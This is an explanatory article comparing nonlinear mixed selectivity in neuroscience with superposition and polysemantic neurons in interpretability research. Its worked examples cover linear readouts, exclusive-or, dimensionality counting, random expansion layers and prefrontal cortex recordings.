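# Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition as explanations of neurons that respond to several features

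## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to several features?

Many neurons, in brains and in artificial neural networks, respond to more than one feature. A feature is any property of the input or task that a network may represent, such as "contains a dog". A multi-feature neuron is any neuron that responds to more than one, whatever the reason. Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition are two explanations of such neurons. Nonlinear mixed selectivity comes from neuroscience, where researchers explain these neurons by what they allow downstream cells to compute. Superposition comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained artificial networks, where the usual explanation is that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

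### Neurons, activity space and linear readouts

An artificial neuron multiplies the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The result is a single number, which researchers can read exactly for any neuron and any input.

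Recording from a biological neuron is harder. The experimenter places an electrode in or near the cell and counts the electrical spikes in a window of time. Because the count changes from trial to trial, the experimenter averages it over repeated trials of the same condition. A condition is one combination of values of everything the experimenter varies, and the average is the cell's firing rate in that condition. The data cover only the cells that the electrodes happened to reach and the conditions that the experimenter chose.

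In both cases the activity of a population is a list of numbers, one per neuron, which defines a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If three neurons fire at 5, 0 and 12 spikes per second, the population is at the point (5, 0, 12). A different condition moves it to a different point.

Interpretability researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when every feature has its own direction w and the activity h of the layer is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value f of its feature:

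h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Suppose "contains a dog" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons. A dog in the picture then raises the first neuron's activity by 0.6 and the second's by 0.8, and other features in the picture add their own contributions. The step from feature values to activity is linear, but the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the image (detecting a dog takes many layers). The notation also makes features look better defined than they are. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and are tentative even about the one they prefer.

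A linear readout is a downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of neurons' activities and, if it classifies, compares the sum with a threshold. Geometrically, the threshold is a flat surface through activity space (a line for two neurons, a plane for three), and the unit responds to points on one side of it. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) use the linear readout to judge what information a circuit can plausibly use. Their example is the retina, which already contains all the information needed for visual recognition, but in a form that only something as elaborate as the visual system can use. Testing only whether a population contains the information is therefore too lenient. A single neuron can compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold, so the next neuron along could act on any information that a linear readout can extract.

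### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists classify neurons by their responses to task variables, features that the experimenter controls and that have a value on every trial. For example, an experiment might have two task variables, a stimulus S and a context C, each either 0 or 1. The firing rates below are for three hypothetical neurons, based on examples in *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) and scaled to a maximum of 20 spikes per second.

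| Condition | Pure: 20(1 − S) | Linear mixed: 20(1 − (S + C)/2) | Nonlinear mixed: 20(1 − S×C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, C = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| S = 0, C = 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| S = 1, C = 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| S = 1, C = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one task variable, here the stimulus. In linear mixed selectivity, several variables affect the response but each contributes separately, so changing S from 0 to 1 lowers the firing rate by 10 spikes per second in either context. In the nonlinear mixed neuron, the same change has no effect in context 0 but silences the cell in context 1, which no sum of separate contributions can reproduce.

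There is a quick check. Write r(S, C) for the firing rate. If the rate is a sum of a part that depends on S and a part that depends on C, then

r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0,

because each part enters as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign. The pure neuron gives 0 − 0 − 20 + 20 = 0 and the linear mixed neuron 0 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 0. The nonlinear mixed neuron gives 0 − 20 − 20 + 20 = −20. Real firing rates are noisy and the answer is never exactly zero, so experimenters use statistics. Tye and colleagues describe the usual procedure: fit a regression that predicts the firing rate from the task variables, add products such as S×C as extra predictors, and classify the neuron as nonlinear mixed if the extra terms significantly improve predictions on data held out from the fit.

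Such a neuron is simple to build. Suppose a cell adds an input carrying S to another carrying C and fires in proportion to how far the sum exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0, its responses to the four conditions, in the order of the table, are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is linear mixed selectivity. With the same wiring but the threshold at 1, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the cell fires only for the combination of S and C.

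Researchers define "mixed selectivity" differently. Fusi and colleagues reserve the term for the nonlinear kind, as do Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, while Tye and colleagues also include the linear kind. A more serious problem is that the label depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to written praise and to spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity for the two, but pure selectivity for the total amount of praise. Similarly, a neuron that fires whenever S and C are equal has nonlinear mixed selectivity for S and C, but an experimenter who had defined a single variable "stimulus matches context" would call it pure. Vaccari and colleagues add that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed ones that nobody has tested with enough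 variables.

### Polysemantic neurons

The corresponding term in interpretability is "polysemantic". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies it to artificial neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs. Its best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the neuron detects some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, a technique that starts from random noise and adjusts an image step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activity. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element. The network also has a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. This neuron is not polysemantic, because the pictures it responds to all show dog heads, even though they look very different.

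An observer who judges that features are unrelated can be wrong. For example, someone who believed that whales were fish might consider a neuron that responds to mammals polysemantic.

The two labels also rest on different kinds of evidence. Every task variable has a value on every trial, so a neuroscientist sees how the neuron responds to combinations. An interpretability researcher typically collects the inputs that excite a neuron most, and two of its features, such as a cat's face and the front of a car, may rarely appear in the same photograph. The word "polysemantic" therefore leaves open how the neuron responds when two of its features occur together, and its selectivity could be linear mixed or nonlinear mixed.

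### Where the two vocabularies came from

The idea of mixed selectivity came from recordings in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. The traditional view, as Fusi and colleagues describe it, treated neurons like gears in a clock, each with its own specialized function. Recordings from monkeys did not fit this view well. Training a monkey on one demanding task engaged about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, and if those cells were all specialists, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. The more natural conclusion was that a cell does more than one job and behaves differently in different contexts, a property that Fusi and colleagues named mixed selectivity.

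Tye and colleagues recall that somebody at a major meeting objected to mixed selectivity, accusing one of them of turning the cortex into "a bowl of porridge". They trace the computational idea back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine whose intermediate neurons received random connections from the inputs. This mixing let a simple readout classify patterns that it could not have classified directly from the inputs.

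The term "polysemantic" entered the interpretability literature through work on image models. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives the cat-and-car neuron as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas", and as a reason to doubt that single neurons are the right units for understanding a network. Three years later, Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and proposed "superposition" as the reason they exist. They had found a car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 whose signal the next layer spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs.

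### The two explanations

In the neuroscientists' account, the network has to make information usable by a simple readout. If every neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, no linear readout can respond selectively to certain combinations of task variables. Neurons that combine the variables nonlinearly, and in sufficiently different ways, spread the task conditions over more dimensions of activity space. This dimensionality expansion allows a linear readout to compute many more functions.

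Under superposition, a network has more useful features to represent than neurons, so it represents them along overlapping directions. The overlap causes some interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues argue that the benefit of representing more features can outweigh this interference if the features are sparse, because features that are absent from most inputs seldom interfere with each other.

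The two explanations are typically applied in nearly opposite settings. A monkey experiment may involve three task variables and hundreds of recorded neurons, which are more than enough to represent the variables. An interpretability researcher assumes a network has thousands of neurons and far more features than neurons.

### Responses and reasons

"Mixed selectivity" and "polysemantic" describe how a neuron responds, while "dimensionality expansion" and "superposition" are proposed reasons for those responses. Elhage and colleagues keep this distinction when they introduce superposition as "one explanation" of polysemantic neurons, but researchers often blur it. Neuroscientists use "nonlinear mixed selectivity" both for the response and for the theory about its purpose, and interpretability researchers sometimes treat "polysemantic" and "in superposition" as synonyms.

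If a layer gives each feature its own direction and has more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature, because every direction involves at least one neuron. But a neuron that responds to several features doesn't imply that the layer has more features than neurons, and a layer of two neurons is enough to show this.

Let f₁ be the value of "contains a dog" and f₂ the value of "contains a car". A layer with one dedicated neuron for each has activities a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂. Now rotate the two directions by 45 degrees:

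a₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

a₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

A dog alone produces the activities (0.71, 0.71), a car alone (−0.71, 0.71), and both together (0, 1.41). A ReLU neuron's activity cannot be negative, but adding a constant of 0.71 to the first neuron keeps its activity at or above zero, and a readout can subtract the constant. Each neuron now responds to both dogs and cars, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call both polysemantic. The features are not in superposition, though, because there are only two of them in two dimensions and their directions are still at right angles. A readout can recover each feature without interference, using f₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and f₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

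The rotation does not expand the layer's dimensionality either, and both neurons have linear mixed selectivity. So neither explanation applies to these neurons, even though they respond to several features.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same rotation to justify defining superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Under their definition, each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy. Rotating the whole layer changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between directions, so it can neither create nor remove superposition. If the same two-neuron layer had a third feature, some overlap would remain under any rotation, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

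In some layers, nothing prevents a trained network from ending up rotated like this. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. If you apply any invertible transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the model has different axes but produces the same outputs. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of a layer with a ReLU a privileged basis, and normally use the word "neuron" only for those axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

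The pressure to align features with neurons may also be weak. If misalignment hurts performance mainly on inputs that contain both features, and each feature occurs independently in one input in a hundred, then only one input in ten thousand pushes training to separate them. Features could therefore stay misaligned even in a layer with more than enough neurons. This could explain some polysemantic neurons, but it is less convincing for the cat-and-car neuron, whose features seem too unrelated for an accident of alignment to be the obvious explanation.

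Some computations call for neurons that respond to several features. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply two numbers x and y directly, but it can approximate squares with straight segments, and the product follows from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The neurons that approximate the squares respond to x + y or to x − y, and therefore to both inputs. A researcher who varied x alone and then y alone would find many neurons that respond to both and might well suspect superposition, although the layer has only two numbers to represent.

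## How does nonlinear mixing help a linear readout?

A mouse that finds an unfamiliar berry may hesitate to eat it, since the berry could be poisonous. If it then smells the same berry on another mouse's breath, it has reason to think the berry is safe. Tye and colleagues use this example to show that the right response to a cue often depends on the context. A neuron that helps the mouse decide whether to eat has to take both into account. Whether a weighted sum and a threshold are enough for this depends on how the neuron's inputs represent the cue and the context.

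### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever when either a tone or a light is on, but not when both are on or both are off. Let a be 1 when the tone is on and 0 when it is off, and define b the same way for the light. The rat should press when exactly one of them is 1, which is the exclusive-or of a and b.

If one neuron fires at rate a and another at rate b, the four conditions are the corners of a square. A readout with weights w₁ and w₂ responds when w₁a + w₂b is greater than its threshold θ. To solve the problem it would have to meet four requirements:

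- neither on: 0 ≤ θ
- tone only: w₁ > θ
- light only: w₂ > θ
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last requirement. On the square, the two conditions that require a press are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

Now add a third neuron that fires at rate ab, meaning only when both the tone and the light are on. A readout with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 solves the problem:

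| Condition | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Light only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tone only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

No number of extra neurons with pure or linear mixed selectivity would have helped. Their responses all satisfy r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0, the additivity check from the previous section, and so does any weighted sum of them. But exclusive-or requires the readout's weighted sum to be above the threshold for (1,0) and (0,1) and at or below it for (0,0) and (1,1), which makes the left side of that equation negative.

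The third neuron can have any response that fails the additivity check, not just the exact product, as long as the readout's weights suit it. For example, the nonlinear mixed neuron in the previous section's table fires at 20 spikes per second unless both variables are 1. If the readout gives this neuron a weight of 0.1, keeps the weights of 1 on a and b, and has a threshold of 2.5, the totals for the four conditions are 2, 3, 3 and 2. The readout therefore still responds only when exactly one variable is on.

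The third neuron lifts one corner of the square out of its plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. Fusi and colleagues describe the same geometry using sound intensity and visual contrast. With additive neurons, a linear readout can pick out all the loud sounds or all the low-contrast images, but it cannot pick out the conditions in which one is high and the other low. Once the points form a tetrahedron, a plane can separate any of them from the rest.

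The third neuron does the nonlinear computation before the signal reaches the readout. A circuit built for this one task could do the same with a dedicated neuron, so exclusive-or alone is a weak argument for having a population of mixed neurons. The stronger argument is that one population can serve many readouts, including readouts for tasks the animal has not learned yet, and each new task requires changes only to the readout's weights. How many tasks one population can serve depends on its dimensionality.

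### How many dimensions can a population have?

Call a code additive if all its neurons have pure or linear mixed selectivity. Its dimensionality has a low ceiling. A variable with k levels can make at most k different contributions to the population's activity, and k points span at most k − 1 dimensions (two points lie on a line, three on a plane). Contributions from different variables simply add, so their dimensions add too. Fusi and colleagues include one more dimension for the constant offset, which a readout can adjust through its threshold. For variables with k₁, k₂, … levels, the limits are

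additive code: 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + …

nonlinear code: k₁ × k₂ × …

The second limit is the number of conditions. In the exclusive-or example, the two limits are 3 and 4. Without the offset they are 2 and 3, the dimensions of the square and the tetrahedron. The gap grows quickly with more variables and more levels. With ten levels per variable, the limits are 19 and 100 for two variables, and 28 and 1,000 for three.

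Fusi and colleagues stress that a nonlinear code reaches its maximum dimensionality only if the neurons are also diverse. A thousand neurons that all fire at rate ab contribute only one dimension. The maximum also depends on how many conditions evoke distinguishable activity. If a monkey reaches for one of 27 targets, but each group of three neighbouring directions evokes roughly the same activity, the maximum is about nine rather than 27. For the same reason, a simple task yields a low-dimensional representation no matter how many neurons the experimenter records.

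### Why does dimensionality matter so much?

A readout sorts the conditions into two groups, and P conditions allow 2^P such groupings. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a linear readout can make. If the conditions are points in general position (in a plane, no three on a line; in three-dimensional space, no four on a plane) and D is the dimensionality including the offset, the number is

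2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, D−1)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For the square, P is 4 and D is 3, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 groupings. The missing two are exclusive-or and its opposite. For the tetrahedron D is 4, the sum gains another 1, and all 16 are available.

With 20 conditions there are 1,048,576 groupings. A linear readout can make 2,320 of them, or about 0.2%, when D = 4, exactly half when D = 10, and all of them when D = 20. In general, it can make half the groupings when D is half the number of conditions. That half contains 2^(2D−1) groupings, so if the number of conditions stays at twice D, each extra dimension adds two conditions and quadruples the number of groupings the readout can make. In this sense, the number of classifications grows exponentially with dimensionality, as Fusi and colleagues put it. If the number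 of conditions is fixed, the growth stops once the readout can make every grouping.

Real task variables often produce points that are not in general position, and then Cover's formula gives only an upper limit. Three variables with two levels each put eight conditions at the corners of a cube, where four corners share each face:

| Neurons available to the readout | Dimensions, with offset | Groupings available out of 256 |
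|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 104 |
| also ab, ac, bc | 7 | 254 |
| also abc | 8 | 256 |

For the cube, Cover's limit is 128 groupings, but a linear readout can produce only 104. Adding neurons that combine two variables at a time raises the number to 254, leaving out only "an odd number of variables is on" and its opposite. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from mixing variables in pairs, and the neuron that mixes all three adds only those last two groupings.

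No animal needs all 256 groupings, and the count gives useful and useless ones equal weight. It measures how flexible the readout could be, which is reasonable to consider for a brain region that has to support unforeseen tasks but much less relevant for one whose task never changes.

### Random connections are enough

Neurons that mix variables nonlinearly do not need carefully chosen weights. Suppose three threshold neurons like the one in the previous section receive a and b with random weights. Neuron 1 has weights 0.9 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6, neuron 2 has weights 0.8 and −0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, and neuron 3 has weights −0.3 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.2.

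| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Readout: −r₁ + 2r₂ + 2r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tone only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

None of the three neurons computes anything with an obvious name, but a readout with a threshold of 0.5 now solves exclusive-or. Only the readout's weights had to be chosen for the task. Other random weights in the layer would have been less useful. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6 would never fire, so a random layer needs some spare neurons.

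*Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics* (Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues, 2010) examines how many extra neurons nonlinear mixing requires. It models a network that stores the current rule as an attractor, a pattern of activity that sustains itself. The study found that if the network must respond differently to a stimulus depending on the rule, it needs neurons selective for combinations of stimuli and mental states. Neurons with random connections to the network and to the sensory inputs provided this selectivity. On average, a task required only about three times as many of these neurons as a network designed specifically for it would need. The number grew only linearly with the number of events and mental states, provided that each neuron responded to a large proportion of events.

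A threefold overhead is small for a layer that needs no design, and some brain circuits look like random expansions. Fusi and colleagues note that in the fruit fly's olfactory system, the connections onto the Kenyon cells, which receive the odour signals, appear to be random. The mammalian cerebellum has a similar layout on a larger scale. In the cat, a single Purkinje cell, which is an output cell, receives signals from about 200,000 granule cells, and these receive theirs from about 7,000 input fibres (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023, *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*).

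The nonlinearity can also come from the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can produce a larger response than the same inputs spread out. In *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, Somashekar and Bhalla (2025) considered random connections from several ensembles, groups of neurons that are active at the same time. They calculated the chance that at least one connection from each ensemble lands on the same short stretch of dendrite.

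One of their configurations, based on the hippocampus, has a connection probability of 5%, ensembles of 100 neurons, and 50-micrometre stretches of dendrite, with a total dendritic length of about 10 millimetres per cell. Each stretch receives an average of 0.05 × 100 × 50/10,000 = 0.025 connections from each ensemble, so the chance that it receives at least one from each of M ensembles is roughly 0.025^M. With 200 separate stretches per cell and 100,000 cells, about 300 cells would combine three given ensembles, about 7 would combine four, and probably none would combine five. Counting overlapping stretches raises these numbers, but each additional ensemble still makes such a combination far less likely.

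In most of the configurations that Somashekar and Bhalla tested, some cells could be expected to combine three or four ensembles. But the combination affects the whole cell's firing only if the dendritic nonlinearity is strong and the background activity is low. Random wiring therefore easily produces small combinations but hardly any large ones. The shortage of large combinations may matter little, since pairs already gave a readout nearly all the flexibility in the example with three variables.

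### Coding level: telling inputs apart or treating them alike

Whether random neurons are useful also depends on how often they fire. In the model that Xie and colleagues study, a vector x holds the task variables and the activity of the expanded layer is

h = max(0, Jx − θ)

where J is a matrix of random weights and θ is a threshold that all the neurons share. Raising θ lowers the coding level, the fraction of conditions in which a neuron is active (on average, this is also the fraction of neurons active in any one condition).

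The coding level affects how much the activity for one input overlaps with the activity for another. A readout can distinguish two inputs most easily if they activate different neurons. But an input is never exactly the same twice, and the readout should treat a noisy copy like the original, which is easier if the two activate mostly the same neurons. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this conflict in 2013, in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*.

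The size of the effect can be calculated for a large layer with normally distributed random weights. Of the neurons active for one input, the table shows the share that are also active for a noisy copy, whose correlation with the original is 0.9, and the share that are also active for an unrelated input.

| Coding level | Shared with a noisy copy | Shared with an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 50% |
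| 0.1 | 69% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 1% |

Lowering the value from 0.5 to 0.1 removes most of the overlap between unrelated inputs and moderately reduces consistency. Lowering it further to 0.01 reduces consistency by almost as much again but removes little more overlap, because little is left. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi found that the best value depended on the task but was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they analysed.

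Xie and colleagues confirmed part of this result and limited its scope. When they trained readouts to sort random patterns into two categories, performance was best at coding levels below 0.1, whatever the number of patterns, the amount of noise or the number of task variables. When they trained readouts on outputs that vary smoothly with the input, as in controlling a movement, the best coding level was much higher for slowly varying outputs, especially with few training examples. With a smooth output, similar inputs need similar outputs, so overlap between their representations lets the readout apply what it learned about one input to the other. Lowering the coding level gives the layer more dimensions, which makes these slowly varying outputs harder to learn.

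So high dimensionality is worth having when similar inputs may need different responses. Much of the theory uses random-pattern tasks, which are an extreme case because a pattern's category is unrelated to the categories of similar patterns. Results from those tasks probably overstate how much expansion a circuit needs for ordinary perception and movement.

### What does mixing cost?

The most obvious drawback of nonlinear mixing is the number of neurons it can require. A code with a neuron for every combination of ten two-level variables would need 1,024 neurons, and twenty variables would take over a million. Tye and colleagues conclude that a simple circuit cannot encode all possible mixtures at once. They propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals called neuromodulators could select which variables the circuit mixes at any moment. A random layer also needs far fewer neurons, because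 it only has to contain enough combinations for the tasks at hand.

Noise is a more serious problem, because it can make a grouping unusable even if a linear readout could separate it without noise. With the neurons a, b and ab, a readout that detects the tone can place its boundary 0.5 away from every condition. For exclusive-or, the best boundary is only about 0.2 away from each condition, so noise less than half as large can cause an error. More mixed neurons, or stronger responses from the existing mixed neuron, would increase that distance.

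Noise can also make dimensionality look higher than it is. If four conditions lie on a plane, trial-to-trial variation will move the measured points off it, and a readout may appear to solve exclusive-or. Fusi and colleagues point out that such a solution fails on new trials, where the noise is different. They also note that large noise can be harmless. If many neurons fluctuate together, the points move along one direction in activity space, which does not affect a readout that relies on differences at right angles to that direction.

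Generalization to new conditions is harder to preserve. Suppose an animal learns to respond to the tone while the light is off, and then the light comes on for the first time. With pure neurons a and b, a readout trained in the dark puts all its weight on a and works just as well in the light. If instead each of the four neurons fires in only one condition, only two of them are active during training in the dark. Both are silent when the light comes on, so the weights learned for them don't help. Tye and colleagues describe the general problem as losing the ability to exploit regularities in the world, since a representation that keeps every situation distinct also hides what the situations have in common.

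But this drawback comes from complete mixing, which a population doesn't need for maximal dimensionality. The neurons a, b and ab put the four conditions at the corners of a tetrahedron, so a linear readout can separate them into any two groups. A readout trained in the dark still puts its weight on a, because b and ab are silent throughout the training, and it keeps working when the light comes on. A population with mixed neurons can therefore generalize if it also contains strong signals for the separate variables.

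In some tasks the extra dimensions have no use. An animal that has to judge which ear receives the louder sound needs only the difference in intensity between the two. Fusi and colleagues show that a readout trained on a few examples can do better after the activity has been reduced to that one dimension, because it can no longer fit accidental variation in the others. They suggest that the brain has to discard irrelevant variation first and then expand what remains into more dimensions.

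### Does mixing make it harder to recover the original variables?

A readout that benefits from combinations may still need the separate variables, and two theoretical studies seem to disagree about how well mixed responses preserve them. Recordings suggest that when two objects are in view, a neuron's response is often a combination of its responses to each alone, such as a weighted average. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015), Orhan and Ma calculated how precisely an ideal observer could recover the individual objects from such responses. They found that common forms of mixing can severely reduce this precision, usually by more than a large drop in firing rates or a large increase in noise would. The loss grew with the number of objects.

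A simplified version with two neurons shows why. Let the stimuli have values s₁ and s₂, and let each neuron respond mainly to one of them:

r₁ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂

r₂ = (1 − w) s₁ + w s₂

Subtracting gives r₁ − r₂ = (2w − 1)(s₁ − s₂). With w = 1 there is no mixing, and the responses differ by as much as the stimuli do. With w = 0.6 the difference shrinks to a fifth, so an observer must multiply it by five to recover the original, which also multiplies the noise. With w = 0.5 the neurons respond identically and the difference is lost. Orhan and Ma found that part of the loss is recovered if different neurons mix the stimuli in different proportions. They also derived conditions under which mixing does no harm.

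Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their stimuli have K features, each with n possible values. A code of order O has, for each set of O features, one neuron for every combination of their values. With two shapes and two colours, the code of order 1 has neurons for square, triangle, red and blue, and the code of order 2 has neurons for red square, blue square, red triangle and blue triangle.

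A red square activates two neurons in the code of order 1. Changing its colour switches one neuron off and another on, so the two responses are √2 apart. In the code of order 2, a red square activates one neuron, and changing the colour again switches one off and another on. The distance is the same, but the second code uses half the activity. The general result is that

(smallest distance between responses)² / energy = 2O/K

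where energy is the sum of the squared firing rates. More mixing therefore puts the responses further apart for the same energy. When Johnston and colleagues add independent noise of equal size to every neuron, an ideal decoder makes fewer mistakes, and the difference can be enormous. For two features with five values each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, their approximation gives an error rate of about 3 in 100,000 without mixing and about 2 in a billion with it.

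Higher-order mixing again requires more neurons. Six features with ten values each require 60 neurons for a code of order 1 and a million for a code of order 6. When Johnston and colleagues also counted the energy needed to maintain each code's neurons, mixed codes still performed better than unmixed ones whenever the total energy budget was at least n²K², for K features with n values each. The best order was often between no mixing and complete mixing.

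Three differences in assumptions explain most of the disagreement with Orhan and Ma, and the form of the mixing seems the most important. Averaging the responses to two stimuli moves the population's responses closer together, while giving each combination its own neuron moves them apart. Orhan and Ma also found harmful nonlinear rules, so the difference is not only whether the mixing is linear. Population size also matters, because Johnston and colleagues let the number of neurons grow with the amount of mixing. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in the example with shapes and colours both codes have four neurons and the mixed one still does better.

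The remaining difference between the two studies is how they measure error. Orhan and Ma used Fisher information, which measures how finely responses distinguish neighbouring values of a continuous stimulus. Johnston and colleagues mainly counted how often a decoder chose the wrong stimulus. They argue that Fisher information reliably predicts performance only when noise is low, which it probably isn't when neurons have less than a tenth of a second to respond. But their results also depend on the measure. With a completely mixed code, a decoder makes few mistakes, but they are random, so it is as likely to confuse an orientation of 90 degrees with 180 as with 100. When they measured squared error and energy was scarce, pure codes and codes with less mixing did better than complete mixing. Letting each neuron respond to a range of similar values made the errors smaller but more frequent.

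Bats appear to use both mixed and pure codes. Johnston and colleagues cite recordings of neurons that track the horizontal and vertical direction of a bat's head. When the bat is manoeuvring quickly and there is little time to read the signal, more of these neurons have mixed selectivity. On long, steady flights, more of them have pure selectivity, which allows a finer estimate of direction.

If mixing improves reliability, brains might mix variables even when no readout needs the combination. Johnston and colleagues looked for this in recordings from monkeys that sorted moving patterns into two categories and, on some trials, also made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in both tasks, 31 responded to particular combinations of category and eye movement. Mixing clearly occurs even where it has no use for flexible behaviour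 in the task. It is less clear whether it exists to improve reliability, because random connections and a threshold would produce mixed neurons even if they had no benefit.

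## What do recordings from brains show?

Besides mixed neurons, the theory predicts that a linear readout of a real population should be able to group the conditions in ways that no additive code allows. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues tested this on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, and later studies adopted much of their method.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

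On each trial a monkey saw an object, waited through a short delay, saw a different object and waited again. The rest of the trial depended on the task. In the recognition task, the monkey saw a test sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the original. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials.

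The first object came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. An additive code for these conditions has at most eight dimensions: three for the first object, three for the second, one for the task and one for the offset.

Most of the 237 recorded neurons responded to at least one of the three variables at some point in the trial, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One cell responded to object C when it came first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

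Rigotti and colleagues did not record all 237 neurons at the same time, so they built artificial trials by combining each neuron's activity on one trial with other neurons' activity on different trials of the same condition. This removes any fluctuations that the neurons shared, although a check suggested that this hardly affected the results.

### Decoding a variable without selective neurons

By the traditional criterion, a neuron is selective for the task if its firing rate, averaged over objects, differs between recall and recognition. A neuron can fail this test even though the task changes its response to each object. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for object A in the recall task and at 10 in the recognition task, and the rates are reversed for object B. Its average is 15 in both tasks, so it does not count as selective for the task.

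Rigotti and colleagues tested how much information of this kind the population carried by removing the traditional selectivity from every neuron. They added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for the two tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then tried to decode the task from the whole population. Accuracy began at chance but rose steadily as the monkey saw the objects, compared with a peak of nearly 100% in the original data. The same procedure gave similar results for the identities of the first and second objects.

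The rise makes sense geometrically. Before the first object appears, there are only two conditions, recall and recognition, and they can't be told apart if their averages are equal. With 24 conditions, 12 for each task, any weighted sum of the neurons' activity must still have the same average for both tasks, so a linear readout can't classify every condition correctly, but it can classify nearly all of them. For example, if the sum is 1 in eleven of the recall conditions, −11 in the twelfth and 0 in all the recognition conditions, both averages are 0, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 23 of the 24 conditions correctly.

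The responses to combinations therefore carried enough information to identify the task. This does not show that the monkey's brain relied on them, because the unaltered neurons also carried the simpler signal that the analysis removed.

### How many groupings could a readout make?

The 24 conditions allow 2²⁴ groupings, or about 17 million. Rigotti and colleagues trained linear readouts to give the same output on every trial of a condition, and used held-out trials to estimate the number of groupings, N, that a readout could make reliably. They converted this number into an estimate of dimensionality:

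d = log₂ N

If a readout can make every grouping, d is 24, which is also the true maximum. Below the maximum, the formula is only a rough guide. For example, the additive code for the cube in the previous section had four dimensions and allowed 104 groupings, but the formula gives the base-2 logarithm of 104, which is about 6.7.

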